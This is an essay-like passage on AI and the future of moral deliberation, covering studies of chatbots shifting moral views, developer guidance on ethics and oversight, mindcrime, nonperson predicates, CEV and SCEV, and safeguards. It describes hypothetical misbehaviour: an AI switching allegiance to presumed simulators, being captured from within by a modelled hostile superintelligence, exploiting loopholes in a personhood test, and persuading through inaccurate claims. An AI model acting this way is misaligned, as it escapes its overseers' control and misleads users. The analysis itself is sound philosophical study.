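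Even if some companies train their models to be honest, users can choose other models. Suppose someone holds a mistaken moral view and asks ten independent AIs about it, each of which has a 10% chance of endorsing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A person who listens only to the AI that agrees will feel more confident without having learned anything. Corrigibility doesn't prevent this, because the AI is doing what the user wants. Public institutions could consult several systems and publish all their answers, but private users don't have to.

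### How far AI can change people's minds

Conversations with AI can also change people's moral views, even when users did not intend to reconsider them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarianism.

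Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory. Immediately afterwards, they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 1.0 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7. This first experiment had no group that discussed the dilemmas without a chatbot or with a neutral one, so it can't show how much discussion alone would have changed people's views, though that would not explain why the two groups moved in different directions. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had deeply internalised the principles, but a two-week follow-up using the same dilemmas is weak evidence for that.

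In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 mostly young people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to change some of these ratings, while a control chatbot avoided moral discussion. In the full follow-up sample, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. In a smaller group of 26, ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

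The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial position, so successful persuasion would lower high ratings and raise low ones. But extreme ratings often move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move moral judgements in either direction, but not that people's views became better or worse, or that their behaviour changed.

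The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The figures below compare the change in rating with the change after a neutral conversation.

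| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when an AI or human had made inaccurate claims.

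In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation decision had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

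The results from Hackenburg and colleagues are a problem for the proposal that AI should map the arguments while humans judge, because supplying a large amount of relevant information is what made the AI persuasive. An assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone could still sway its user by listing 30 considerations on one side and ten on the other. Because the effect fades, people have some protection if they wait several months before an important decision, but less if they ask the same AI every day. The study did not test philosophical questions, however, and its AI was told to persuade people. Its participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so friends or trusted teachers might do better against an AI. The results also don't mean that an AI can make anyone believe anything.

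### What developers tell models about ethics

Developers have to decide how much of their own moral outlook to put into a model. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to have good values of its own, treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, take moral intuitions seriously and remain uncertain about which moral theory is right. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally explain the main positions fairly and keep its opinion to itself. It should not influence people in ways it would be uncomfortable telling them about.

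Anthropic also wants Claude to put safety ahead of ethics where they conflict, even if Claude's own moral reasoning points the other way. Safety here includes not undermining legitimate human oversight, so Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it should not deceive or resist the people overseeing it. This is one answer to the conflict Dai describes, since Claude can doubt that human instructions are right without acting against human control. It is still unknown whether training can preserve both the doubt and the restraint in a much more capable system.

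OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, gives a model less of a moral outlook. OpenAI wants its models to help users find the truth, represent significant viewpoints fairly and avoid flattery, without an agenda of their own. They may refuse harmful requests but should not take on additional goals, such as enforcing morality. This reduces the danger that a company will impose its views on hundreds of millions of people. But a model that presents every moral question as a balance of viewpoints may also influence its users, perhaps by making them think no view is better than another. Neither company's document is evidence that its models behave as instructed.

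MacAskill wants AI to be something between a tool and an independent moral agent. In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which works equally well on a nail and on someone's head. The other extreme is an AI that pursues its own goals and helps people only when it wants to. He thinks AI should do more than refuse harmful requests, but should not promote a particular moral view. It could have broad prosocial drives, such as encouraging users to consider other people and reflect on their own values, and could nudge them towards choices they would approve of on reflection.

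Wiblin objected that many people would find such nudging creepy, particularly if they did not share the developers' values. MacAskill proposed limiting the nudges to cases where the user would clearly benefit by their own standards, or where society would clearly benefit and the user did not care much. This limit would rule out the most obvious abuses, but it would also leave an AI little room to nudge users about farmed animals, since people disagree about how much the animals matter and many users care about eating meat. An AI with MacAskill's preferred character could still ask users what they thought about the animals' suffering, though users who disliked the question could switch to a different AI.

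## How deliberation about values could itself cause suffering

People who want to postpone questions of value hope to avoid terrible mistakes, but the deliberation itself could cause suffering. An AI might create and harm conscious beings while working out what people would want. People might also reflect carefully and still reach a cruel conclusion, or fight each other before reaching any conclusion.

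### Models of people that are themselves people

Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's own computations, for example by running models of people detailed enough to suffer. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could easily lead to it, because the AI has to predict the considered wishes of billions of people. In his original paper on CEV, Yudkowsky suggested modeling each person's mind in detail. If an AI tried out 1,000 versions of each of eight billion people, it would run eight trillion models.

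This would cause suffering only if all of the following were true:

1. The AI makes its predictions by running detailed models of people.
2. Some of the models are detailed enough to be conscious.
3. Some of the conscious ones have bad experiences.
4. Nobody makes the AI use a safer method.

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* compares predicting a person to predicting a planet. Astronomers deduced that Neptune existed because Uranus was not where their moment-by-moment calculations placed it. Accurately predicting a person may also require a step-by-step simulation. If someone asked a good enough model of Fred who it was, it would answer that it was Fred and that it was conscious, for much the same reasons Fred would. The moral problem arises if the model is a person, even if it is not Fred.

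Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, adds that an AI unsure whether a person is unhappy might run thousands or millions of unhappy models of that person. It would then delete the models that did not fit the evidence, and the article counts this as murder. That moral claim is separate from the concern about suffering, since painlessly deleting a contented model would cause none. An AI could also contain conscious programs that were not models of anyone, such as one that allocates memory, though these might not feel pain.

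The usual reply is that an AI capable of modelling people this well would have more efficient methods. A pollster can forecast an election without imagining each voter's day, and an AI might work with probabilities over many possible thoughts instead of computing one exact train of thought. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows whether such a model would be unconscious, because the parts that stand for uncertain details still interact when the model runs. He also worries that a less advanced AI might create a conscious model of its programmers before it was capable of avoiding this. The argument from efficiency is convincing for questions about large groups but weaker for CEV, which depends on how particular people would respond to long arguments.

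It is also possible that no computation is conscious. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively holds that a computer could have experiences if it carried out the right computations, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would have them. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anything wet. If he was right, running a model of a person cannot hurt anyone. No experiment has settled the question. But someone who was 90% confident in Searle's view should still expect a tenth as many victims as someone who rejected it, which would be several hundred billion if the full number were several trillion.

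### Asking an AI which computations are conscious

It would help if an AI could identify conscious computations before anyone ran them, but it might have to run some to learn how. For example, it might predict what people would conclude after thinking about consciousness for a thousand years, and that prediction could require detailed models of people that are themselves conscious. When a reader of *Nonperson Predicates* asked why an AI could not solve the problem itself, the reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

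*Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* gives a reason to work on alignment before machine consciousness: an AI that shared our values would hopefully look after any conscious machines, including itself. That may be true once the AI knows which machines are conscious, but shared values would not protect the minds the AI creates while finding out. The AI might avoid this problem by studying brains and comparing theories, which human philosophers apparently do without creating conscious minds. We do not know whether this would still be harmless if the AI considered its examples in far more detail than a philosopher can.

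Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know" for any program. It may return "don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "not a person" for a program that is a person. This requires less than a full theory of consciousness, because we only have to be sure that certain programs are not conscious. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe, but the AI could then not run any programs. A useful test has to return "not a person" for models that predict people well, which are the hardest to judge.

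Even a tiny error rate matters at this scale. If an AI runs a trillion models and the test wrongly clears one person per billion models, the AI creates 1,000 persons. One participant in *Seq Rerun Nonperson Predicates*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested accepting an imperfect test that learns from labelled examples, like a spam filter. If a tenth of the trillion models were persons and the filter caught 99.9% of them, it would still let 100 million through. There is also no reliable set of programs labelled as persons and nonpersons for the filter to learn from, whereas people can tell a spam filter which messages it got wrong.

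The errors would probably also be systematic. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* warns that the pressure to model humans accurately tends to lead an AI to loopholes in the test. If the test blocks the most accurate models of a particular human, the best one left may be a person whom the test fails to recognise. People also cannot safely approve whole categories of program. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle run a person, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer. Butnaru, commenting on LessWrong, pointed out that the test must not commit mindcrime itself, so it cannot run a program to find out whether the program is a person.

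Another reader questioned whether personhood is all or nothing. Bostrom and Shulman think that the amount and quality of experience vary by degree, and that significant consciousness requires a lot of computation. If they are right, a test could clear very simple programs. For more complex programs, someone would have to decide how much possible experience is too much, which is one of the moral questions people hoped to leave until later.

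### Modelling distant or hostile minds

An AI thinking about values might want to know what other civilisations have concluded. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if those civilisations consist largely of digital minds, they may judge us by how we treat our own early digital minds, and that we have moral and prudential reasons to consider their view. But Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* advises developers to prevent early AI systems from thinking about aliens at all. An AI that models aliens might create conscious ones. It might also model a hostile superintelligence well enough for the model to take control of the AI from within, or predict that such a mind would threaten something terrible, and give in to the threat.

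Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a more unusual danger. Suppose our AI predicts that a distant superintelligence is running a million copies of it with identical experiences. If our AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it will be almost certain that it is a copy. An AI built to do what its programmers want might then decide that its real programmers are whoever is running the simulation, and start serving them. This could happen without any message from the distant superintelligence, because our AI's predictions about it would be enough.

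This scenario requires an AI that reasons about what causes its experiences and whose goals depend on the answer. The AI must also expect distant minds to want influence over our part of the universe, and to act as though their choices determined the AI's predictions about them. A critic argued in the comments that an AI should learn from its mistakes after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation. The reply was that the prediction might not be a mistake if the copies really existed. The critic also thought that giving every copy equal weight was an error in itself.

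This seems the least likely way for deliberation to cause suffering, because it depends on so many guesses about minds nobody has observed. It would also lead to vast suffering only if the hostile mind wanted suffering, used it as a threat or did not care about it. Keeping early AI away from the subject would sacrifice little, since, according to Arbital, no known task requires such a system to think about distant superintelligences. People would find the subject harder to avoid when deciding whether to leave some galaxies for others.

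### Conclusions that leave the victims out

People could reflect on their values for a long time and still want others to suffer, or not care whether they do. This would lead to vast suffering only if these attitudes had enough influence on the result and the victims were unable to resist.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They focus on the possibility that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable. The desire for revenge and the preference for one's own group are plausible examples. Long reflection might lead people to give up such values, but it might also make people better at defending them.

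Fanaticism could spread during the reflection too. Bostrom and Shulman worry that political movements, religious authorities or employers will press people to alter their minds to become more loyal. Rival factions could then drive each other to ever greater commitment.

Arbital considers a world in which 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who, even after ideal reflection, would let people own conscious artificial beings as slaves. It proposes that the AI first work out everyone's CEV, then check whether the people who contributed to the project would accept the result on reflection. If not, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors would also reject this version on reflection, the AI would shut down. The contributors would have only a veto, and it would protect artificial beings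 only if the contributors would care about them on reflection.

A cruel minority could also win if the negotiating rules were bad. One way to combine people's wishes is to imagine delegates bargaining on their behalf and, if they fail to agree, to choose one person at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what AI should aim at, noticed a flaw in this. Suppose 99% of people want a good world, worth +1 to them, and 1% want to torment everyone else, which the others value at −100. If the negotiations fail, the majority can expect

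0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would do better to give the minority everything in return for a promise not to torment anyone, even though this would leave the majority at 0. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. Forbidding torment even when negotiations fail would remove the minority's advantage, but someone would have to make that moral choice before the bargaining began.

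CEV does not extrapolate the wishes of animals or digital minds. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV) instead. Under SCEV, a superintelligence would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better conditions. Moret imagines an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of its company's chief executive. It would protect other people only as far as those men or that executive turned out to care about them. He thinks nonhumans are in the same position under CEV but in greater danger, because people already mistreat animals on an enormous scale, digital minds would be easy to copy, and wild animals can go on suffering without any human involvement.

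Arbital replies that once superintelligence existed, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals, so even a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. If we ought to give animals a direct say, our extrapolated wishes could still give them one. Moret thinks this leaves too large a chance of vast suffering.

Moret would have the AI follow the extrapolated wishes of all the beings alive at each moment. If someone created a trillion suffering digital minds alongside eight billion humans, the new minds would outnumber the humans by 125 to 1, and the AI would almost certainly end their suffering. He rejects the alternative of counting everyone who would exist after an action, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds that were trivially easy to please. But his rule leaves a gap, because the trillion minds have to exist, and perhaps suffer, before their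 wishes count.

One objection is that nonhumans might want terrible things. An Arbital page describes extrapolated animals choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Moret answers that the victims' wishes would count too, and that the wish to escape agony is probably the strongest a being can have. It is less clear whether an AI following a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would still be following the squirrel's own wishes, because a squirrel that could reason about ethics would be so unlike any actual squirrel.

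Most people would probably also vote against SCEV. Moret thinks democracy favours it anyway, because everyone affected by a decision has a claim to representation, including humans with no power. This does not give the programmers a right to overrule the voters, but he is right that CEV isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide who counts before the AI starts, and including only existing humans is one such decision.

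The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by an AI. Moret replies that the AI would enhance its models of people and animals and leave the real ones as they are. But this brings back the problem of mindcrime, because SCEV needs a model of every sentient being, including those in pain, and so could create far more conscious models than CEV.

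Moret himself concludes that it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement SCEV. He warns that it could end in a near miss, in which the AI creates many digital minds and overlooks their suffering, and that trying to impose it could provoke a backlash that leaves nonhumans worse off. His argument that nonhumans need protection is stronger than his argument for using SCEV to protect them.

### A nearly right answer applied everywhere

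People who reflect well and get almost everything right could still cause vast suffering if their one mistake was about which beings can suffer, everyone acted on it and nobody found out. Yudkowsky gives a milder example of a nearly right goal, in which an AI that has learned to make humans smile covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A test for sentience that was wrong about one mind in a billion would be more serious. If the Virgo Supercluster supported 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, as Bostrom estimated, people would misjudge 10²⁹ of them.

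Having different regions follow different answers about values reduces suffering only if people elsewhere can see a disaster and stop it, and between galaxies they usually could not. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of being disastrous. If everyone shares one answer, there is a 1% chance of disaster everywhere. If 100 regions each choose their own, there is about a 63% chance that at least one chooses a disastrous answer, but the expected share of regions in disaster is still 1%.

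People could inspect an AI's plan before it acts, but Arbital points out that this would tempt them to overrule a good plan. Ancient Greeks who built an AI to extrapolate their values might have been horrified that the future it proposed had no glorious deaths in battle. But if they had refused to look, they could have missed a fatal error. Arbital's compromise is to let one person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* argues that such checks do not remove the risk of aiming AI at the wrong target, so they are no reason to delay studying what the target should be. A judge can only reject horrors they recognise; Aristotle, for example, might have approved a future with slaves.

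### Rivals who do not wait

Rival groups could use the waiting period to gain power, most likely if they expect to dislike the outcome of the reflection and cannot check what the others are doing. Bostrom and Shulman think that rivals may be more likely to race to grow until one has overwhelming military dominance than to attack immediately, because nearly all future resources are in space. If one country keeps to a pause while its rival's robot workforce doubles every year, the rival's workforce will be 1,024 times its original size after ten years. The rival could then easily impose its values, and nobody could stop it if those values were cruel.

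Digital minds also make conquest more profitable. An attacker who bombs a city destroys its capacity to produce, but a hacker who replaces a population of digital workers can keep the computers running. Rivals could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty against such attacks, but the less skilled side might miss a flaw that the other had hidden in the AI. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

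MacAskill hopes that superintelligence will make the reflection much shorter, but that may not reduce the danger if politics speeds up as much as thinking does. Suppose digital minds live 1,000 times as fast as we do and fight a major war once in every century as they experience it. There would then be a war about every five weeks, and ten calendar years would contain 10,000 years of reflection and a hundred wars.

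### What to decide before the reflection begins

People could adopt safeguards before they start to deliberate, but every safeguard settles something in advance.

| Safeguard | What it mainly guards against | What it decides in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on certain simulations | Mindcrime and hostile minds inside an AI | That some computations might matter morally, and that avoiding harm to them is worth losing some knowledge |
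| A minimum standard against severe suffering | Cruel conclusions, and mistreatment during the wait | That severe suffering is bad enough to forbid, and whose suffering counts |
| Reversible steps | Nearly right answers and early lock-in | That keeping options open can justify leaving some harms in place for now |
| A veto for those affected | Conclusions that sacrifice anyone without a say | Who counts as affected, and that benefits to others cannot override their refusal |

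Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only in approved ways but can still understand material objects and technology very well. It probably couldn't carry out CEV or SCEV, so people would have to do more of the reflecting themselves. It is also hard to build, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists stopping an AI from ever considering a given question as an unsolved problem. To enforce a ban on unapproved models of minds, governments would have to inspect private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else. A ban need not settle much permanently, because people can lift it once they understand consciousness better. If it turned out to be unnecessary, they would have lost some useful predictions, but without it they might by then have created trillions of victims.

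A minimum standard would settle more in advance. It could forbid anyone to create minds in severe suffering or keep them in it, even to serve other aims. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose giving great weight to reducing severe suffering, and Sotala and Gloor argue that almost all plausible value systems would want to avoid suffering risks. If so, few people would lose anything they would still want on reflection. Supporters of harsh retribution would, as would people who value untouched nature if the standard covered wild animals. Limiting the standard to suffering caused by people and AIs would avoid most of the dispute about nature. It would also give extortionists less leverage than a goal of minimising all suffering would, because people can follow a rule against torture even when others threaten to torture.

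The hardest choice is how long the standard should last. A standard that lapses when the reflection ends leaves the question open but offers no protection against a cruel conclusion, while a permanent one overrules whatever people might decide. The case for a permanent standard is still strong for torture, because it is hard to imagine people learning anything that would make them regret the ban. It is weaker for milder suffering, which people often accept for the sake of something they value.

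Requiring reversible steps seems more neutral. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them. For example, a digital mind could save a copy of itself before changing its values, and the copy could later approve or veto the change. But this rule protects future choices better than it protects present victims, because suffering can't be reversed. Restoring a computer to yesterday's state doesn't undo what a mind on it suffered today.

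A veto directly protects those affected, but the most vulnerable can't use it. Animals can't understand the proposals, and minds that do not yet exist can't object to their own creation. Developers could also design minds to consent to misery, so Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds likely to be miserable even if they would approve. A broad veto might also block every plan. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 99.9% chance of accepting a plan, the chance that all of them accepted it would be only about 37%. A cruel group could also demand large concessions in return for its consent, much as in Cederborg's example. People could limit the veto to plans that would make the vetoing group suffer severely, but it would then mostly enforce the minimum standard.
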